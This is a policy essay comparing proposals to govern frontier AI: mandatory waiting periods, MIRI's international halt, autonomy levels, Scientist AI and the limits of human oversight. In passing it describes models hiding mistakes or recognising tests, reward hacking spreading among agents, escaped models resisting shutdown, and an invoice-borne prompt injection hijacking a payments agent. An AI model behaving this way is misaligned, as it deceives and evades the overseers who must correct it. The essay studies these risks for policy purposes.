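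A waiting period before new models can be used might not slow AI development much. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests this with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In the model, a 60-day wait delays artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. The effect is limited because researchers carry on with the best model already cleared for use, which is only slightly weaker than the one they are waiting for. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Both sets of estimates come from the same group's modelling, so they are not independent, and Lifland stresses that his are very uncertain. He also assumes,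 generously, that the wait applies to every small improvement. If it applied only to big jumps, a company could avoid it by improving its models in small steps.

Amodei aimed for an extra year or two. Gould and Bostock found that a 60-day wait gave about 2.1 days of delay for each day of waiting. At that rate, one extra year would take a wait of about 174 days. The wait would probably need to be longer, because the 60-day wait gave less delay per day than the 14-day one. If the model is roughly right, the agency's power to extend the wait matters more than the wait's initial length.

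### OpenAI's limits

A few hours after Amodei published his essay on 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose a limit on how far AI may surpass people. The limit could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. They also propose requiring developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each capability threshold.

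The proof of safeguards is close to Amodei's fifth principle, but the limit relative to people goes further. According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), Altman and Brockman argue that people could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. A developer might therefore have to stop even after solving alignment.

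OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and tying the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's statement omits where the first limit should be, who would check, and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI asks other AI companies to agree to these limits, but without an enforcer, such an agreement would still be self-regulation by a larger group of companies.

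| | Amodei's principles | OpenAI's limits | Employees' letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 60 to 90 days for the wait; capability thresholds for lawmakers to define | No first limit | None |
| Enforcer | "A qualified agency", possibly with private testers | None named | None; the American government would support work on the tools |
| Timetable | Depends on Congress passing a bill | Depends on companies agreeing | None |

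### A request to train a new model

No developer has to go through this whole procedure today, but the proposals fit together well enough to trace a hypothetical request through them. Suppose the law covers training runs above 10²⁵ operations and a developer wants to use eight times that many.

On 1 March the developer sends the agency a risk assessment. It gives the amount of compute the run will use, the abilities the developer expects in the four areas of risk, its previous model's test results, and its plan for monitoring the new one. It also lists the existing models that will help with the work and the date each finished its waiting period.

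A licensed testing organisation checks the forecasts and stages five attempts to steal the weights of the developer's current model. Evaluators already working inside the company check that staff actually use the monitoring described in the application. The agency reads both reports and decides on the application, because neither the testers nor the evaluators have the power to refuse it.

The agency can approve the run, refuse it, or approve it with conditions, such as no internet access or a pause halfway through for more tests. Suppose two of the five simulated thefts succeed. On 15 April the agency refuses, and says in writing that the developer must fix the flaws and withstand a new round of attacks. The developer spends eight weeks on repairs and passes the new round, and the agency lets it start the run on 1 July.

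Training ends 90 days later, on 29 September. The developer needs a new risk assessment before using the model internally, and tests before releasing it. With a 60-day wait, it can't use the model to help build a stronger one until 28 November. If the law followed the rule Anthropic has adopted for itself, the developer could still use the model for safety and security work during the wait.

This refusal was easy to lift because everyone could agree on what would fix the problem. Suppose instead that the evaluators had found the previous model hiding its mistakes from users. The developer retrains it and the behaviour disappears from the tests, but nobody can tell whether the model has become honest or has learned to recognise tests. As worded, Amodei's second principle would let the run go ahead unless the government found an unacceptable risk. His fifth principle and OpenAI's proposal would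 hold it back until safeguards had caught up. With evidence this ambiguous, the decision could depend on which wording applied, and a developer that was refused might have no clear way to get the refusal lifted.

### Capture, delay and ignorance

The most common suspicion is that large companies want regulation because it keeps small ones out. Ojha, in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, believes Amodei is earnest but calls "regulate us" the "mating call of the scaled incumbent". An application that costs $20 million is a nuisance to a company with tens of billions in revenue but could put a start-up out of business.

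Supporters reply that most start-ups would never have to apply. Amodei's framework covers only companies at or near the frontier, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), and Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly asked legislators to spare smaller developers. This protects the many companies that build products with other people's models, but does less for a company trying to catch up with Anthropic or OpenAI, which would face the full cost of compliance just as it became a serious competitor.

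Incumbents could also win over the regulator. Amodei would let states go further than federal law in most areas (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), so a federal agency that favoured incumbents could not weaken every rule by itself. His June proposal also called for protection against political favouritism, because a government that can block a model can use that power to punish a company it dislikes.

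The objection that regulation is slow is harder to answer. Amodei himself writes that Congress can take several years to act, and that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process. In November he wrote that even a six-week delay is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay does matter less to a company when its rivals face it too, and slowing development is partly the aim. Private testers could also handle more applications than a single agency. But legislators would still have to decide what happens when the agency misses a deadline. Letting the training run start anyway would reward developers for overwhelming the agency with paperwork, while making it wait would let an understaffed agency stop the industry without deciding anything.

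Regulators also know less than the companies they regulate, which Amodei accepts as a general problem with regulation. His main answer is embedded evaluators, an idea he borrows from banking, where some supervisors work alongside a bank's employees. He wants the evaluators to examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. He notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry.

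In October 2026 Anthropic voluntarily agreed to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assess its models and safety practices. According to The Straits Times, METR published its finding in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. An agency would need figures like this to decide how long a waiting period should be. But an evaluator with a legal right to enter the company and report to an agency would be in a much stronger position than one working by invitation.

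Even then, someone has to act on the evaluators' findings. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded that its own supervisors had identified weaknesses at the bank but not done enough to make it fix them. An AI agency would also have less certain evidence than a bank supervisor does. Lifland thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment, and he would rather cap the compute that companies may spend on AI research. He still wants the government to be able to block a model, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

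## The case for an international halt

An agency that licenses training runs has to identify the dangerous ones. Advocates of a halt think nobody can do this for the most capable systems, so even a careful regulator could approve a disastrous run. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, "including regulators or an international standards body". They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that did technical alignment research before it turned towards policy in 2023.

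Their case has four steps:

1. Systems beyond human control may come soon.
2. Nobody can show that current alignment methods would work on them.
3. A single failure could be irreversible.
4. So nobody should build such systems until this changes.

The case for a halt requires only a serious possibility that the claim about timing is true. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts the chance that an AI model fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median forecasts for automated AI research range from 2028 to 2033, and they think superhuman AI could follow within months or a few years. The Internet Governance Project, in *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026), disputes that recursive self-improvement would lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. Anyone who shares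 that view can accept that AI speeds up research and still see no reason for a halt.

Doubts about alignment start with how developers train models. They use an automatic process to adjust billions of weights instead of writing the model's goals in code, and nobody can read those weights well enough to predict what the model would do in a situation unlike its training. Scher and colleagues point to easier problems that companies have not solved: users can still trick models into breaking their rules, and models sometimes lie or exploit loopholes in their tasks. These failures are good evidence that current methods are unreliable, but weaker evidence that researchers can't fix them in time.

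Some companies hope to have AI do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that an AI weak enough to be safe may be too weak to solve the problem, while one strong enough to solve it may already be dangerous. They call this plan an "irresponsible gamble". Perhaps the main disagreement between MIRI and Anthropic is whether AI can be capable enough to greatly help researchers while remaining under control.

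Scher and colleagues find the gamble unacceptable because losing it would be irreversible. They think humanity could probably survive large cyberattacks or an economic collapse, but not an AI that took power permanently. Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and fixing it, but Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems capable of taking power, which would leave no chance to learn from a first mistake.

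Some proponents of a halt argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify one. In a 2023 survey that they cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. With about 8 billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction means an expected 800 million deaths, which is hard to outweigh with the benefits of getting AI sooner. But the benefit of a halt depends on how much it reduces the risk. If it lowers the chance of extinction from 10% to 9%, it saves an expected 80 million lives, and if it collapses and a worse race follows, it may save none.

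### Four futures and an off switch

MIRI prefers a halt partly because it thinks the alternatives are worse. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare four ways the world could respond to advanced AI. Under "Light-Touch", governments mostly leave companies alone, much as they did in 2025. In a "US National Project", the American government races to build superintelligence first and uses it to control AI development everywhere. Under "Threat of Sabotage", countries keep one another's AI weak by threatening to attack any project that gets too far. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries first work together to build the means to stop dangerous AI, and later use them.

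| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements. Even the scenario they favour doesn't score low on lock-in, which means the world getting stuck with bad values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship. They list "difficult to implement" as a separate drawback of the halt, so its low ratings are better read as describing a halt that countries agree to and keep.

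The off switch is the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure for shutting down dangerous AI projects worldwide. Building it does not commit anyone to using it, so Barnett and Scher hope to win over people who doubt that AI will cause extinction but worry about terrorism or war. The switch could have several levels, from stopping one rogue system to stopping all frontier development.

A halt could have three stages. Governments would first deal with any immediate emergency, such as an AI that had escaped from its developer. They would next pause frontier development for months or years while they built something more durable. Finally, they would impose a moratorium lasting years, decades or longer. The United States might begin alone, but Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. An agreement between the two countries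 that nobody enforced in other countries would probably gain a couple of years.

Barnett and Scher would lift the moratorium once humanity had "justified confidence" that advanced AI would not cause a catastrophe. They admit that the field lacks even a theoretical roadmap for reaching that confidence.

### What the signers of the superintelligence statement agreed to

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only with broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable and with strong public support. The statement had 71,390 signatures by July 2026. The signers include five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and public figures from the left and the right, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

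Both conditions have to hold, so even a proof of safety would not end the ban if the public still objected. The statement sets no threshold for either condition, and it doesn't specify whose consensus counts or whether the public means one country's voters or the whole world's.

The ban in MIRI's draft treaty would apply much sooner. Scher and colleagues would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which is less than the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ used for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. People could still use existing models and build narrow systems such as self-driving cars. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms for general AI, because otherwise models would keep improving below the limit.

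Under MIRI's proposal, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, outside monitored buildings. If each chip does about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take two weeks to perform 10²² operations and four years to perform 10²⁴. Someone could sign the superintelligence statement and still think the proposal goes too far, so the signatures are evidence of support for MIRI's aim but not for its method.

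Some politicians want to go further than the statement in another respect. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and other American lawmakers unveiled a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes efforts in both the American and British legislatures. In an opinion piece published the day Sanders announced the bill, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments not to wait for another warning shot.

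### How governments could lose the option

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) argues that a halt may no longer be possible by the time better evidence arrives. This answers the reasonable suggestion that a halt is premature and should wait for such evidence.

Barnett's plan for restraint is close to the draft treaty. Governments would ban training above a compute threshold, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that undermines the threshold. Each country would allow international checks. The aim is to prevent anyone from training a "catastrophically dangerous" model, which Barnett defines broadly as one that could cause a catastrophe itself, substantially help to build such a model, or be modified to do either.

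The plan targets training because training is much easier to police than use. Running a finished frontier model takes only a few chips, so once a dangerous one exists, governments would have to watch small clusters as well as giant ones.

Barnett identifies 15 pathways by which governments could lose the ability to carry out the plan, and rates how easily each could be reversed.

| Group | Pathway | What goes wrong | Reversal |
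|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Existing chips | Smugglers, small buyers and governments scatter or hide too many chips | Difficult |
| Hardware | New chips | Production spreads beyond today's few factories and suppliers | Difficult |
| Hardware | Subverted monitoring | Cheats defeat the monitoring of chips, or rivals suspect that they could | Possible |
| Thresholds | Distributed training | Developers spread one large run over many small clusters | Difficult |
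| Thresholds | Algorithmic progress | Dangerous models need less and less compute | Almost impossible |
| Thresholds | New paradigms and inference scaling | A new method needs far less compute, or models become dangerous when they run for longer | Almost impossible |
| Thresholds | Failed research limits | Researchers move abroad or join secret state programmes | Difficult |
| Dangerous models | Development | Someone trains a dangerous model and cannot prove that every copy is gone | Almost impossible |
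| Dangerous models | Release | A developer publishes the weights, or a thief takes them | Almost impossible |
| Dangerous models | Autonomous release | A model spreads by copying itself and resists shutdown | Almost impossible |
| Politics | Dependence and public support | The economy relies on AI, and voters want more of it | Difficult |
| Politics | Company influence | AI companies grow richer and lobby against limits | Possible |
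| Politics | Refused verification | Governments will not let rivals inspect sensitive sites | Possible |
| Politics | Weak deterrence | Governments are unwilling to punish violations | Possible |
| Politics | Geopolitical change | More countries reach the frontier, or the United States and China go to war | Difficult |

Algorithmic progress is probably the hardest of these to deal with, because it happens without anyone deciding to undermine restraint. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. If a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, the requirement would fall to 10²⁴ in a little over four years at the slower rate and in just over one year at the faster rate. Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but they would have to inspect smaller and smaller clusters, and the plan would fail if a single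 consumer graphics card were ever enough to train such a model.

Deleting a dangerous model would not undo its development. Training normally leaves many copies of the weights on different chips and in saved checkpoints, and the largest open-weight models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government that deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival. Even an extreme response, such as shutting down much of the internet, might not stop an escaped autonomous model.

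The pathways also make one another worse. If chips spread or training gets cheaper, inspectors need access to more places, which makes governments more likely to refuse inspections. Military data centres are a problem even for a country that obeys the rules, because it has to convince its rivals that nothing forbidden is happening inside them.

Barnett says there is no clear point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody knows before training a model what it will be able to do. He therefore wants governments to act early, and thinks the first steps would be fairly cheap: tracking existing chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing ways to monitor chips, requiring companies to report what their models can do, and talking to rival governments.

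This is a persuasive case for taking precautions, but none of the five steps stops algorithmic progress, which Barnett rates as almost impossible to reverse. If he is right about the 15 pathways, modest measures can keep a halt possible for a while, but keeping it possible indefinitely would require the research limits that make a halt so contentious. He also gives no dates or probabilities, so a government can't work out from his argument how long it could safely wait.

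### The pause that Anthropic would join

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argue that the world should be able to slow or temporarily stop frontier development so that alignment research and society can keep up. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

Several well-resourced companies in more than one country would have to stop development under the same conditions, and each would need to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who decides. Anthropic left these points open. It warned that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that a company could take the lead by continuing in secret.

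MIRI and Anthropic want some of the same mechanisms, but MIRI's treaty would keep development stopped until someone can show that it is safe, while Anthropic's proposal would let it continue until enough competitors agree to stop. This difference matters most when the evidence is ambiguous or the negotiations fail.

Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he did not think the call was genuine and that a pause was "literally impossible". Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public a few days earlier. Its later decision to delay pre-training is some evidence that the call was sincere, but a short delay by one company is weak evidence of whether rivals would join a long one.

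### Three earlier stoppages

Supporters of a halt point out that people have given up dangerous technology before. Barnett and Scher mention the ban on biological weapons and the phasing out of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but admit that no precedent fits well. Most of the earlier technologies offered modest short-term benefits, whereas AI will probably be very useful right up until development has to stop. Three pauses in biology are a better test in one way, because they interrupted research that many scientists wanted to do.

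In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists publicly asked colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources. One kind would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have joined DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. Researchers appear to have complied. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments, and to keep holding off on the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for the researchers it funded in 1976, and later relaxed them as the work proved safer than feared.

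The pause on recombinant DNA research is the most encouraging precedent for AI, since the researchers raised the alarm before any accident and chose safeguards to match the risk. But the pause lasted only seven months, few laboratories could do the work, and the biotechnology industry hardly existed yet. The scientists could also contain the danger, for instance by using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. MIRI objects that nobody has anything comparable for superintelligence. Biologists also learned from experiments that they could loosen the rules, whereas a halt would forbid the most informative experiments on advanced AI.

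In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for gain-of-function research that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It asked scientists who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause interrupted 21 projects, 10 of which later received exemptions. It ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for such proposals. The review did not end concern about the research, and President Trump ordered another pause in May 2025.

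The pause most resembles a halt to AI in the difficulty of deciding what to cover. Virologists argued that it covered useful work on vaccines and surveillance, much as a compute limit could cover harmless models. But the government was pausing its own funding, which did not bind private or foreign laboratories. Companies pay for frontier AI themselves, so a pause in public funding would barely affect it.

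Limits on human cloning have lasted much longer. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in February 1997, President Clinton barred federal funding for cloning people and asked private laboratories to hold off. Many countries later outlawed it, and a European treaty prohibiting it came into force in 2001. The United States never passed a federal ban. In 2005 the United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration, because governments could not agree whether to prohibit cloning embryos for research as well. That research continued in some countries, but nobody has credibly shown that a cloned person has been born.

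Human cloning shows that a patchwork of laws and strong disapproval can hold back a technology for almost 30 years, without an end date or an inspection agency. But cloning a person brings little profit and no military advantage. One illegal clone would not endanger everyone else, whereas a halt on superintelligence might fail completely if a single project broke it.

### How a halt would end, and who would police it

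A common objection is that an indefinite halt has no clear exit. Past arms-control agreements offer little guidance on how to design one. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed eight major agreements or treaty regimes on weapons and the environment and found none with specific criteria for ending the agreement completely. They mostly set out how a country can leave before the goal is reached.

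The conditions for ending an AI halt that are easiest to check are often the least informative. Anyone can confirm that five years have passed, but that does not show whether superintelligence has become safe. Progress in alignment is far more relevant but harder to verify, and companies with billions of dollars at stake would work hard to satisfy the wording of any test. Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions, including years of successful alignment research, expert consensus, and strong controls on misuse. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but would rather prepare for a long one, which leaders could still shorten.

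Finke proposes a more definite arrangement, in which the limits would last five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing them. If countries could not agree on these, they could extend the limits by two years or end them. A country could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. This arrangement gives governments more reason to join, but it would not satisfy the signers of the superintelligence statement, because the limits could end without any consensus on safety.

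An agreement may also break down before anyone meets the conditions for ending it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries, one of them six months behind. Computing power keeps growing while both pause, so the later a country starts cheating, the faster it can advance. At first the follower would need 12 months to catch the halted leader, but after two years it would need fewer than six. In Gan's main example, deterring cheating becomes too expensive after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, still well short of the five-year pause proposed by the AI Futures Project. These figures depend on assumed costs and benefits, so they are a poor guide to how long a real treaty would last. The mechanism is more useful, because it shows that slowing the growth of computing power would make the agreement in the model last longer.

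The other major objection is that a halt concentrates power in whoever enforces it. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse the power to centralise chips, monitor training and keep track of researchers, but they argue that the current path is worse because between one and ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence with little public oversight. MIRI's *Summary* adds that the danger is lower if many countries build the off switch together than if one country imposes a halt after winning the race. This reply is less persuasive to people who don't already expect superintelligence soon, because a halt would certainly bring new surveillance to prevent a tyranny they consider speculative.

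One way out of a halt could make the concentration of power worse. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) proposes a single international body that would do all the most advanced AI research while everyone else stayed below a global limit on compute. Scher and colleagues also list a globally monitored project among their possible conditions for lifting restrictions. Such a project would end the race between companies, but Finke warns that, if successful, it could become powerful relative to any one of the countries that created it. MIRI's draft also concentrates control of the halt itself, giving it to an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China. Most of the countries living under the limits would at first have no vote on when to lift them.

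## The case for limiting what AI may do on its own

Some researchers think people can build and use very capable models as long as they limit what those models may do on their own. They see the main danger in systems that act without anyone's approval, because a model that only answers questions can't empty a bank account unless someone acts on its answers. They therefore consider a halt, which would keep the most capable systems from existing, more restrictive than necessary.

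In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue for a firm limit on how much control a model is given. The four researchers worked at Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026. They sort systems into five levels by how much the model controls, and they want developers to stop short of the fifth. At the first level, a program only prints what the model produces. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a programmer wrote. At the third, it picks which tools to use and how, and at the fourth, it decides what to do next and when to stop. At the fifth, which they call full autonomy, it writes new code and runs it.

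Mitchell and colleagues draw the line there because, at the first four levels, developers decide what code an agent can access and can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may create ways to act that nobody foresaw, including ways around its safeguards. They examined how more autonomy would affect 14 values, such as privacy, accuracy and safety, and found benefits in some autonomy but no clear benefit in full autonomy. They argue that people should keep some control even over an artificial general intelligence.

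This limit is harder to maintain than it was in early 2025, because coding agents now routinely write and run code. But Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that can do this "beyond predefined constraints", so an agent that runs its code in a sealed-off environment may still be permitted. In that case, the limit depends much more on how well the environment is sealed than on whether the model writes code.

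### Five roles for the person

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) describes Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work and the car industry's levels for automated driving. For AI agents, it adopts the scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which grades an agent by the role left to its user.

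| Level | User's role | How the work goes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential |
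| 5 | Observer | The agent never asks, and the user can only read a log or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from how capable the model is, so the same model could run at any of the five levels. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the range of things an agent can do. A program that can only do sums, but does them all day without supervision, has high autonomy and low agency. An agent that can use the whole web but asks permission before every step has low autonomy and high agency. A developer can therefore limit what an agent can do, when it has to ask, or both.

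To make the levels enforceable, Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates". An independent body would certify the highest level at which an agent may run, given its model, its tools and where it operates. The developer would submit a working agent with evidence that it stays at or below that level, and would have to renew the certificate after adding a new tool. To check the level, evaluators would run the agent on a set of tasks without help, then gradually add human involvement until it succeeded. This would be a good test of how much help an agent needs on ordinary work, but a weaker test of whether it stays within its limits when breaking them is the easiest way to finish.

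### An AI that explains but doesn't act

Yoshua Bengio, the lead author of the *Science* article that called for commensurate mitigations, would go further and build systems with no goals at all. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that current training methods may give an agent goals that nobody intended. Whatever those goals are, staying switched on and gaining power would probably help the agent reach them. Like advocates of a halt, they fear an irreversible failure, but they propose a safer design.

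The proposed system, Scientist AI, has two parts. The first, the world model, produces theories that explain the data. The second uses those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. For instance, it might estimate a 30% chance that a new drug shrinks a certain tumour, and explain why, but it would not order the drug or run the trial.

Bengio and colleagues see three uses for it: helping human scientists, helping researchers build stronger AI more safely, and acting as a guardrail on ordinary agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that chance exceeded a limit set by people. For example, if the limit was 1 in 1,000 and it estimated a 1 in 200 chance that a command would wipe a hospital's records, it would block the command.

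Even a system that only predicts can affect the world, because people react to predictions. An election forecast might change who wins, and a system that learned to exploit this would be pursuing a goal. Bengio and colleagues would therefore ask the system about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no influence. They would also keep its training separate from the effects of its answers. They expect the system to become safer with more computing power, because its training has a single best solution and more computing power brings it closer to that solution.

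Scientist AI was a research plan when it was published, and Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, later in 2025 to pursue it. However, a user can turn a good predictor into something like an agent by asking which action would best achieve a goal, carrying it out, and asking again. A short program could do this automatically. The design may keep the system from having goals of its own, but somebody would still need to control how people use it.

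### Permissions, approvals, caps and reserved roles

Most proposals for limiting autonomy combine narrow permissions and human approval with caps on how long an agent may run or how many agents may work together, and with rules that reserve certain roles for people however well a machine could fill them. The waiting period before a new model may help build its successor is a narrow, temporary rule of this last kind.

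Permissions work even when nobody is paying attention. Caps on running time limit how far an early mistake can spread before someone checks. The case for capping the number of agents is newer. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test whether they copied one another's cheating. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

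These results are a good reason to be careful with large groups of agents. But cheating spread because the agents could see one another's work, so a developer might achieve more by restricting what agents share than by reducing their number. Separating a group after the first cheat may be too late, because Vaid also found that the habit lasted. On a new problem with no record of anyone else's work, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

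The best-known approval rule is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people's credit, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, at least two competent people must usually confirm the match before anyone acts on it. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

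Whether Article 14 applies to a system depends on what the system is for and hardly at all on how capable it is, so an extremely capable agent that pays a company's suppliers would probably fall outside it.

Deciding whether to use nuclear weapons is the clearest case of a role reserved for people. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement is not binding, comes with no inspections, and covers only the decision itself, not the warnings that inform it. Mitchell and colleagues recall that in 1980 American computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and that people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. If one AI system had interpreted all the warnings, a president could have had full control of the decision but no way of knowing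 that the attack wasn't real.

### A payments agent at three levels

Suppose a company connects an agent to its bank account to pay the 1,000 invoices it receives each month. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent with this kind of access could drain the account. Suppose ten of the invoices are fraudulent and good enough to fool the agent. Eight come from a new supplier, give changed bank details or ask for more than $5,000, while the other two look routine.

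When the employee acts as an operator, the agent prepares each payment and the employee approves it. When the employee is an approver, the agent pays routine invoices itself and asks about the 60 that are new, changed or large, including the eight frauds. When the employee is an observer, the agent pays every invoice and the employee reads a log the next morning. The table assumes that the employee spots 90% of the frauds they are asked to check.

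| Employee's role | Invoices checked before payment | Time | Frauds stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 1,000, at 3 minutes each | 50 hours | 9 |
| Approver | 60, at 10 minutes each | 10 hours | 7.2 on average |
| Observer | None | Reading the log | None |

In theory, an employee acting as operator stops the most fraud, but only if they check the thousandth invoice as carefully as the first. If they spot fewer than 72% of the frauds, an employee acting as approver stops more in a fifth of the time.

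The company can also have its bank limit the agent's payments to $50,000 a day. If a criminal takes control of the agent by hiding instructions in an invoice, the company can lose at most $50,000 a day until someone notices. The limit applies even when nobody is watching the agent. But if the company runs ten agents with separate limits, it could lose $500,000 a day, so it needs a limit on the total as well.

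### How well people supervise machines

Whether the operator or the approver is safer depends on how much people notice. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had volunteers monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right and some with no aid. Those with the aid did worse. They missed problems it failed to flag, and they followed its wrong advice even though reliable instruments contradicted it.

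Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by incorrect AI suggestions. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess mammograms alongside suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 46% of the time when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%.

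Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and concluded that people mostly cannot do the supervising that the policies require. He also thinks the policies can do harm, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who signs off its decisions, and then blame that official when something goes wrong. Green would make agencies show in advance that the algorithm suits the task and that the proposed oversight works. Article 14 falls well short of that standard in asking that overseers remain aware of automation bias.

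The most direct evidence about AI agents comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is a tool in which Claude writes and runs software, and for most of its history it asked the user before running each risky-looking command. Users approved 97% of these requests. The approval rate alone is weak evidence, since most commands are harmless, so Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. At the overall rate, an employee checking invoices in the payments example would stop one or two frauds out of ten.

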